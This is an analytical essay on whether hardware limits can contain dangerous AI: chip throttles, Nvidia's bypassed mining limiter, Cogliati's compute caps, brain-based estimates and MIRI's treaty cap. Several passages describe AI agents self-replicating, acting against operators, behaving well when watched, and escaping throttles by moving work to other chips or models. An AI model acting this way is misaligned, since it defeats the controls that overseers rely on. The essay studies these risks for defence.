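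The agent could also switch to a model that needs less computation. Such a model isn't always weaker, although Ma and colleagues count the switch as a success for the defender on that assumption. The 35-billion-parameter model uses 3 billion parameters per token, so it reads about a ninth as much data for each token as the 27-billion-parameter model. If speed depends mainly on the amount of data read, switching to it would more than make up for a fivefold slowdown. In the Palisade tests, the newer version of the 35-billion-parameter model was also better at breaking in than the 27-billion-parameter model, although it produced fewer working copies.

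A compromised system can also make up for a throttle by using more chips. Five GPUs throttled to a fifth of their speed, each running one agent, together do about as much work as one GPU at full speed. No single line of reasoning gets faster, but many attacks divide easily into separate tasks. If every one of the 1,200 agents in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had run at a fifth of its speed, they could still have done as much reasoning in a day as 240 agents at full speed. A throttle has to cover all the chips the agent can reach, or the agent will move its work to one without a throttle.

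### Who decides when to slow the chip

Ma and colleagues leave detection to others but mention two possible triggers. A circuit on the chip could assess the model's behaviour, which would require better methods for interpreting a model's computations. Alternatively, a trusted outside authority could send a command, which the chip would verify cryptographically before acting on it. An attacker can't forge such a command without the key but might block it. A chip could instead slow down whenever it stops receiving valid permission to run at full speed, but then a network failure, or an attacker who blocks the permissions, would slow legitimate work as well.

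Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent jobs a day and one of them is hijacked. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of hijacked jobs and wrongly flags one per cent of normal ones will flag about 100 normal jobs a day. Shutting down every flagged job would be hard to justify. Slowing them for ten minutes while someone checks is much less disruptive, which is the best argument for throttling over an off switch. The OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop the test after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, might have agreed to slow it down.

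A throttle can't help until it is triggered. Companies typically take days to notice an intrusion, so a throttle that depends on a person noticing the attack will usually come on after the attack is over. The throttle has to be connected to an automatic monitor that the agent can't reach.

### Which compromises a throttle can reach

A throttle works well against a system that an attacker has hijacked with planted instructions, because the model stays on the operator's chip and the agent needs it for every step. It also works well against a model with altered weights on that chip. If infected machines elsewhere send their requests to the throttled GPU, they all slow down, at least until they switch to another model. The throttle doesn't affect an infected camera at the same site if the camera uses a model on somebody else's hardware.

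An AI system that turns against its operators by itself is just as easy to slow down as one hijacked by an outsider, but it is probably harder to detect, because there is no planted message for a scanner to find and the system may behave well whenever it expects to be watched. A permanent limit doesn't depend on detection, which is one advantage of stunting over throttling. A participant in the reading-group discussion *Superintelligence 13* suggested running a new system at a hundredth of the speed of a human brain during testing. That would be very inconvenient, but the delay may be acceptable for a short test of a system nobody trusts yet.

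Limits on the operator's hardware don't affect stolen weights, because the thief runs them on other hardware. A throttle could slow the stolen model only if the thief's chips had one too and an outside authority could trigger it. The thief could avoid this by keeping those chips offline or using older ones. Slowing the original also doesn't slow copies that have already left the operator's network.

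The throttle also has little effect when one short action does the harm. A 200-token command that deletes a company's backups takes 4 seconds to write at 50 tokens a second and 20 seconds at 10, and nobody can intervene in the extra 16 seconds. Sending out a password, making a payment or opening a valve takes no longer. The throttle does not slow ordinary malicious code that the agent has left on other machines either. For these cases the operator needs to limit what the agent may do, for example by requiring a person to approve any deletion.

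Other hardware limits cover different compromises, so it makes sense to combine them.

| Kind of compromise | Throttle on the operator's chip | Model locked to its hardware | No capable machines nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacked by planted instructions | Slows it | Keeps its own weights from running elsewhere | Prevents full copies nearby, but not remote commands |
| Altered weights on the operator's chip | Slows them | May prevent them from loading, if the chip checks them | Prevents full copies nearby |
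| AI system acting on its own account | Slows it once someone suspects it | Keeps its own weights from running elsewhere | Prevents full copies nearby, but not remote commands |
| Stolen weights | No effect | Hinders the thief if the key stays inside the chip | No effect |
| Copies already running elsewhere | No effect | Too late if they are already running | No effect, except on further copies at the site |

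These limits do little against copies already running elsewhere. Only the throttle weakens an agent still running on its original chip, and it delays the harm rather than preventing it.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Ma and colleagues assume that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the chip, and that no software can reach the throttle. A limiter that Nvidia sold in 2021 shows how a limit can fail when it depends partly on software.

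Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many gaming cards that ordinary customers couldn't get them. In February 2021 Nvidia released a card, the GeForce RTX 3060, that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, but ran games normally. Nvidia said that the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software through which the computer controls the card) checked one another, so changing just one of them wouldn't remove the limit.

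Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit on some systems. It withdrew the driver, but people had already saved copies. It then put the limiter on more of its cards. By that August, mining programs could recover about 70 per cent of full speed on limited cards. In early 2022 a criminal group broke into Nvidia, stole internal data and demanded that the company remove the limiter. In May, about fifteen months after the limiter was introduced, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum abandoned mining that September.

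Miners did not have to alter the chip, which could still slow itself down, because they bypassed the part of the system that decided when it should. Recognising a language model may be harder than recognising Ethereum mining, which repeats one fixed calculation. The Princeton throttles avoid this difficulty by slowing anything that uses memory the way a language model does. But something still has to switch the throttles on, and an attacker will look for weaknesses in that mechanism first.

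Limits that a chipmaker sets permanently in the factory have a better record than limits that firmware can change. In 2009, owners of some AMD processors sold with two or three cores found that a motherboard setting could switch on the disabled cores. A manufacturer can prevent this by permanently cutting the connection. A throttle can't be protected this way because someone has to be able to turn it on and off. Its controls could instead be placed on a separate management processor that the main computer can't write to, with a key that the operator keeps elsewhere.

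The comparison with mining is too pessimistic in one respect. Miners owned their cards, could experiment on them for months and earned money from every improvement. A hijacked agent usually runs on a chip whose owner wants the throttle to work, and each failed attempt to bypass it may alert that owner. Someone who has stolen a model and runs it on their own hardware is in the miners' position and can make as many attempts as they like.

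## Where would a safe hardware limit lie, and would it stay safe?

Throttling the owner's chips can't slow a stolen model running on other hardware. The most drastic answer is to limit every computer in the world, so that a dangerous AI system has nowhere to run. Estimates of a safe limit differ by a factor of billions.

### From the Commodore 64 to the supercomputer

*Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?* (Cogliati, 2025), a personal blog post, argues for strictly limiting the computing power available to unknown AI programs. The idea came from nuclear engineering. Engineers can calculate how much uranium they can safely keep in one place, but nobody can calculate from a computer's speed, memory and running time whether an AGI could arise on it. So in an earlier version of the argument, Cogliati ranked some well-known machines by judgement. The last column of the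 table adds how many 4-bit weights each machine could hold.

| Machine | Memory | Operations per second | Cogliati's judgement | Weights it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 25 thousand | Almost certainly safe on its own | 130 thousand |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1975 | 8 MiB | 160 million | Probably safe from creating an AGI by accident | 17 million |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a small hobbyist computer | 4 GiB | 13.5 billion | Unknown, but thousands together are probably dangerous | 8.6 billion |
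| IBM's Watson, from 2011 | 16 TiB | 80 trillion | Probably dangerous | 35 trillion |
| A top-ten supercomputer of 2023 | 1,000 TiB | 60 thousand trillion | Almost certainly dangerous | 2,200 trillion |

The supercomputer is 2.4 trillion times as fast as the Commodore 64 and has 17 billion times as much memory. Cogliati is confident only about these two extremes, and almost every computer now in use lies between them.

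His case for the Commodore 64 starts from what an AGI would need in order to escape. It could manipulate people, which takes fluent language. It could manipulate its physical surroundings, which takes some ability to simulate them. Or it could take over other computers. A typical person knows about 20,000 words, and a plain list of just 10,000 takes up 75,880 bytes, more than the 65,536 bytes in 64 KiB. A crude simulation of a cube of matter, ten points along each side, doesn't fit either. If each point needs nine numbers of 4 bytes, and the program stores a state before and a state after:

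1,000 points × 9 numbers × 4 bytes × 2 states = 72,000 bytes

Cogliati extends the language argument to 512 KiB. Language programs commonly represent a word's meaning as a list of at least 100 numbers. With 100 one-byte numbers per word, 512 KiB holds about 5,000 words. The 2025 post calls 64 KiB of total storage definitely safe and 2 MiB very likely safe.

The case for a Cray-1 limit is that programmers have had that much power since 1975, and ordinary desktop computers have offered it since the late 1990s, yet nobody has built an AGI on a machine of that power. Cogliati adds that a fruit fly's brain, with about 50 million synapses, has roughly as much memory as a Cray-1 and no general intelligence.

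Watson counts as dangerous partly because Cogliati thinks it could have trained LaMDA, a Google language model from 2022, in under a year. That calculation uses a training speed of 123 trillion operations a second, which appears to be the speed of one of the 1,024 chips that Google used. If all the chips are counted, Watson would have needed more than a century. Watson could still have held LaMDA's 137 billion parameters many times over, and a machine's ability to run a model matters more for containment than its ability to train one.

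### What the argument proves

Turing's result about programs in general does not apply to a computer with limited memory, so someone could in principle prove that no program on a given machine is dangerous. But 64 KiB of memory can be in 2^524,288 states, far too many to check one by one. A proof would therefore need a general argument about what can fit in that memory, and Cogliati attempts one.

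The conclusion of the vocabulary argument is probably right at 64 KiB, but the argument supports it without proving it, because words compress well. In the 1970s, the Unix spelling checker stored about 30,000 words on a machine with 64 KB of memory. It could only recognise words, though, and fluent speech requires much more than a word list. The transformer that gizmo64k built for the Commodore 64 is better evidence, because it produces broken sentences.

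The third escape route, taking over other computers, doesn't require fluent language or simulation. Cogliati acknowledges that viruses have done it for decades, and the worm for wireless sensors took about one kilobyte. A Commodore 64 is therefore safe only if the other computers it can reach are just as weak.

The historical argument for the Cray-1 is weaker, because the fact that nobody has written an AGI for such a machine doesn't show that the machine couldn't run one. People can train a model on a large computer and then move it to a small one. The esp32-ai chip has 24 MB of memory and flash, three times the Cray-1's memory, and it runs a story-writing model that no programmer in 1975 knew how to make. Cogliati calls the Cray-1 safe only from creating an AGI by accident, which doesn't cover a stolen or escaped model, since that model has already been created.

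Outside storage is also a problem, because a processor can use a disk as slow memory. Cogliati therefore counts all rewritable storage toward the 2 MiB limit. The consumer computer proposed in 2025 runs 10 million operations a second and has 512 KiB of memory and two 720 KiB floppy drives, for a total of 1,952 KiB. Cogliati thinks a drive for small recordable CDs could probably be allowed too, after more research, because a program can write to such a disc only once, which makes it a poor substitute for memory.

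That reasoning fails for language models, which read their weights but don't change them while running. A small CD holds roughly 200 MB, or 400 million weights at 4 bits each. One version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 350 million weights and wrote fluent English, although it often made little sense. The proposed computer could run a model of that size by reading the whole disc for every token. At the original CD speed of 150 KB a second, this would take about 22 minutes per token, or a day and a half for a short paragraph. The small rewritable memory would also restrict the model to short texts. Such a model would be too slow to be dangerous, but it would still be fluent, which the 2 MiB limit was supposed to prevent.

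Cogliati would also consider a modem of 1,200 bits a second. It would be too slow to deliver a large model's weights at a useful rate, but it could send a 2-kilobyte result to a model elsewhere in about 13 seconds. If one powerful computer survived, all the weak ones with a modem could use it through remote inference.

Finally, people can connect computers that are each below the limit. Cogliati suggests setting the legal limit at least a thousand times below the level believed to be dangerous. It would take about 4,100 Raspberry Pis to match Watson's memory and 5,900 to match its speed, so a Pi would meet that margin, but Cogliati would still keep desktop computers well below a Pi. Mirai had hundreds of thousands of devices, far more than a thousand, but a model split across slow connections loses much more speed than the number of machines suggests. The margin should therefore depend on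 the network as well as the number of computers. A thousandfold margin may be generous for computers connected by dial-up modems but too small for those in a data centre.

### Estimates based on the brain

Cogliati works up from machines that seem too small. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, works down from the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible with the computing power of one brain. The estimate is for running an AGI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after people have widely learned how to build one. It multiplies three numbers:

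10^14 synapses × at most 1 signal per second × 1 operation per signal = 10^14 operations per second

Byrnes considers this a very conservative upper bound, because programmers wouldn't have to imitate each neuron. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, a nearly perfect imitation of a 3-megahertz games console from 1990 needed a 3-gigahertz PC, while imitations that were good enough to play ran on 25-megahertz PCs. Byrnes would cut the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100 for this reason, though he offers no calculation for it.

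The RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming card, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second, close to the upper bound. Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC with this card could run a human-level AGI at human speed.

The memory estimate is more doubtful. Byrnes first put the knowledge stored in an adult brain at about 10 GB, partly by comparison with language models. This matches what a person would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years. In 2024, after a reader pointed to Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised some 9,000 books, Byrnes raised the estimate to at most 100 GB but kept the 75 per cent figure. The RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of its own memory, so 100 GB wouldn't fit on it. A processor that could read 10 GB about a hundred times a second could read 100 GB only about ten times a second.

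Critics object that a gaming card reaches its advertised speed only on dense tables of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. By one estimate, a card would need about 10^17 operations a second to imitate the brain, because most of its work would be multiplying by zero. Another critic gets the same total by allowing 1,000 operations per synapse each second for the chemistry of learning. A computer engineer, counting one byte per synapse, estimated 68 terabytes of weights, far more than any gaming PC holds.

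Byrnes replies that these objections assume an AGI would have to copy the brain's layout. Existing models handle language, images and speech with a tiny fraction of 68 terabytes. That is a good reply for abilities that models already have, but it doesn't establish how much hardware inventiveness like von Neumann's would take. Byrnes says he is most likely to be wrong because researchers might miss some efficient principle of the brain and use brute force instead.

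Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, gives a much lower estimate. Byrnes quotes his view that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995, though it could take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes found no written justification for either claim and doubts the one about the 286, which can address only 16 MB of memory and is too slow even to process live video. The claim about 1995 is harder to refute, because nobody knows how efficient an AI program can become. It also has little effect on policy, because if a gaming PC is enough, the hardware is already in ordinary homes, and a lower figure only adds older PCs.

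### The cap in MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed a limit in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of the treaty, which the United States and China would lead. It would cover any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or 15,840 trillion operations a second. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on a task together.

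The treaty would require owners to move hardware above the cap into facilities that inspectors can monitor, but it doesn't ban that hardware. The 28-nanometre figure only defines what the treaty calls an advanced computer chip. People sometimes summarise the treaty as banning chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, but it doesn't.

The proposed treaty caps unmonitored clusters at 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory and says that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The cap is meant to leave households unaffected while making secret training runs too slow to be worthwhile. The treaty prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and the largest unmonitored cluster would take two years to reach that limit at full speed, or four at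 a more realistic half speed. A reader of the proposal considered the cap too strict and suggested 64 H100s, arguing that 16 would need about 2,000 years to match the largest training run of 2025.

How this cap relates to human-level AI depends on whose estimate is right.

| Estimate for one human-level AI | Operations per second | Compared with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's home computer from 1995 | Roughly 10^8 | The cluster could run over 100 million |
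| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | The cluster could run about 160 |
| Byrnes's critics | 10^17 | One would need 6 clusters |
| Median of 108 forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site | 3 × 10^17 | One would need 19 clusters |
| Imitating a whole brain, Cogliati's upper limit | 10^18 | One would need 63 clusters |

The cap does very little to contain models that already exist. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough for two copies of the trillion-parameter Ergo at 4 bits per weight. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, it would need about 1,400 GB, slightly more than the sixteen H100s have. But the cap limits operations, not memory, so an owner could stay under it by using chips with more memory each.

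Scher and colleagues designed the cap to stop people from training new systems. They acknowledge that if someone has already trained an AI that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well, which would be more invasive. Under their treaty, the self-replicating agents from the Palisade study would still find plenty of legal hosts, since each copy needed only one or two data-centre cards.

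### Could a limit rule out the wrong AI?

Cogliati's *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* objects to setting any hardware limit without knowing where the danger starts. Let A be the least hardware that can run any AGI, and E the least that can run an ethical one, meaning an AGI that can choose actions that don't harm other beings. Every ethical AGI is an AGI, so E can't be lower than A. E is probably higher, because a designer could make an ethical AGI smaller by deleting the parts that work out whom an action would hurt.

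If the limit falls between A and E, people can build a harmful AGI but not an ethical one. A government that lowers its limit from above E into this gap could therefore make the world less safe while trying to make it safer. Cogliati acknowledges that there might be no gap if every AGI worked out ethics by itself.

One reader replied that the gap makes no practical difference. Very few possible AGIs are ethical, the reader argued, so one built by people who did not know how to make it ethical would almost certainly be harmful, however much hardware it had. Cogliati answered that the gap matters if there is some chance, say 10 per cent, of surviving such an AGI.

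Even then, the argument works only under a narrow condition. If q is the chance that an AGI built under the higher limit is ethical, and every AGI built under the lower limit is harmful, the lower limit is worse only if:

chance of an AGI under the lower limit > (1 − q) × chance of an AGI under the higher limit

If q is 10 per cent, the lower limit does more harm than good only if it reduces the chance of anyone building an AGI by less than a tenth. A limit with so little effect would hardly be worth enforcing anyway. The argument becomes serious if researchers learn to make AGIs reliably ethical, since q would then be high.

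Another reader pointed out that what people can build depends on their knowledge as well as their hardware. Nobody yet knows how to build an ethical AGI on a computer of any size, so a ban could be useful if researchers use the time to learn how. Cogliati replied that E is a physical constant, the minimum with the best possible technology. But policy has to deal with the hardware people need with the methods they know.

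The argument also has a more practical version for today's models, because some safeguards use a second model to monitor the first. If a processor has only enough memory for one model, it can't run the monitor too, but an attacker can use the model without a monitor.

### How far consumer hardware lags behind

A limit set today also has to work against later models. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, an RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used tests of knowledge and reasoning, a combined index, and a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

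Epoch warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models of any size on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. If small models benefit as much from public questions, the lag for models that run on one gaming card would be more like 10 to 16 months.

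Newer figures cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI has found them an average of four months behind the best closed models on its combined index since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that they trail by six to seven months in cyber skills, which matter most for an AI system trying to spread. The same page reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

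These lags don't apply to a single gaming card, because the strongest open-weight models need a server. Kimi K3 at 4 bits would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s. But if someone can download a model and later shrink it or train a smaller one on its answers, the lag for large models is the first part of the delay before the same ability reaches a gaming PC. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any ability of the best models is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

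### How fast models become more efficient

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance falls. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, then fitted a trend that accounts for differences in score. For the best-value models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year from April 2024 to late 2025. Part of that came from cheaper chips and part from competition between companies. When they looked only at open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, the price still fell by a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

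The rate varied widely with ability. On a test of difficult science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. The data on software engineering, from 19 models, were too sparse to show whether there was any progress.

Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower memory requirements. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, costs less to run than a dense model of the same size but needs just as much memory. Gundlach and colleagues cite separate evidence that models of a given quality are getting smaller, but they don't give a rate. The two 35-billion-parameter models in the Palisade study show the same kind of improvement at a fixed size.

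Training has become more efficient as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of given ability fall by a factor of 3 each year. Their cap would have to fall equally fast to keep blocking the same abilities. It would drop from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years, and would reach ordinary PCs one to two years later, by MIRI's comparison with consumer hardware.

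This is why the treaty also restricts research into AI algorithms, which its drafters admit is controversial. In an emergency, the technical body that runs the treaty could lower the cap for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of normal progress, and another such invention could arrive with little warning.

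### A fixed memory limit after two years

A simple formula shows what happens to a memory limit that nobody changes:

equivalent memory today = limit × (yearly gain in efficiency)^years

Suppose the memory needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, as the algorithmic part of the price does. After two years, one gigabyte would support the same ability as nine gigabytes today. At the slowest rate Gundlach and colleagues found, a factor of 1.7 a year, it would support the same ability as almost three. For each memory limit, the table gives the largest model that fits at 4 bits per weight, then the size of today's model that a model that large would match in two years.

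| Memory limit | Largest model today | Equivalent after two years at 1.7 a year | Equivalent after two years at 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MiB, Cogliati's "very likely" safe level | 4.2 million parameters | 12 million | 38 million |
| 1 GiB | 2.1 billion | 6 billion | 19 billion |
| 8 GB, a cheap laptop | 16 billion | 46 billion | 144 billion |
| 32 GB, one RTX 5090 | 64 billion | 185 billion | 576 billion |

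After two years of progress at the faster rate, a device with 2 MiB would run roughly the equivalent of the story-writing model on the esp32-ai chip, so that limit has a comfortable margin. A device with 1 GiB would run the equivalent of a 19-billion-parameter model, which is larger than the 14-billion-parameter model that copied itself in the Fudan tests. A cheap laptop would match the 122-billion-parameter model that needed two H100s in the Palisade study.

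These projections are rough because both rates come from prices, and the true rate for memory may be lower. Gains must also slow at small sizes, because knowledge takes up space however well a developer trains the model. An attacker can partly avoid this limit by letting a small model look facts up, as the Toronto worm looked up published security flaws.

The limit would have to shrink over time to give the same protection. At the faster rate, a limit of 1 GiB would have to fall to about 114 MiB after two years. A government would need to either collect computers it had declared safe two years earlier or stop research on making models smaller, and stopping research wouldn't make people forget the methods they already know.

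### What a low limit would cost

The computer that Cogliati proposes for consumers could handle text-based email, simple word processing and basic games. A phone with 12 GB of memory has 23,000 times as much. A 3 MB photograph wouldn't fit on the computer's two floppy disks combined, and would take more than five hours to send at 1,200 bits a second. Mobile networks, modern medical scanners and current weather forecasts all depend on far more powerful machines. Cogliati would give up a computer with 24 GB of memory for a world without the risk of an uncontrolled AGI or nuclear war. But he warns that an immediate ban would cause chaos, and that computing power also helps protect people from other dangers, such as climate change.

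A milder version would let people have computers with 1 GiB of memory and a speed of a billion operations a second if they accepted a licence that forbids AI research. This hardware could still run a 2-billion-parameter model at about four seconds per token, so the restriction would depend largely on the licence, which someone who had stolen a model would ignore.

Stopping production would be easier than collecting existing chips, since the machines that print advanced chips are specialised and few companies make them. Cogliati suggests allowing only circuits with features of about 10 micrometres, enough for something like a Commodore 64. At 0.35 micrometres, manufacturers could make desktop computers as powerful as a Cray-1. But existing chips would keep working for years, and people would hide some of them. According to Epoch's review of 2025, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips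 doubles every ten months, so a government that waits two years will have about five times as much computing power to find.

A stricter limit would also give a greater advantage to anyone who broke it. One hidden RTX 4090 would be eight million times as fast as Cogliati's legal computer, and the police searching for it would have only 1985-level computers. Even collecting 99 per cent of gaming cards would leave many that could host a model, which needs only one.

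Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies very burdensome measures. If they are right about the risk, giving up most modern computing could be worth it, but only if the limit worked. Cogliati's own figures leave it uncertain whether a limit much above 2 MiB would. Scher and colleagues don't propose going that far. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. Their cap spares households most of the burden, but it leaves every gaming PC able to host an AI system.
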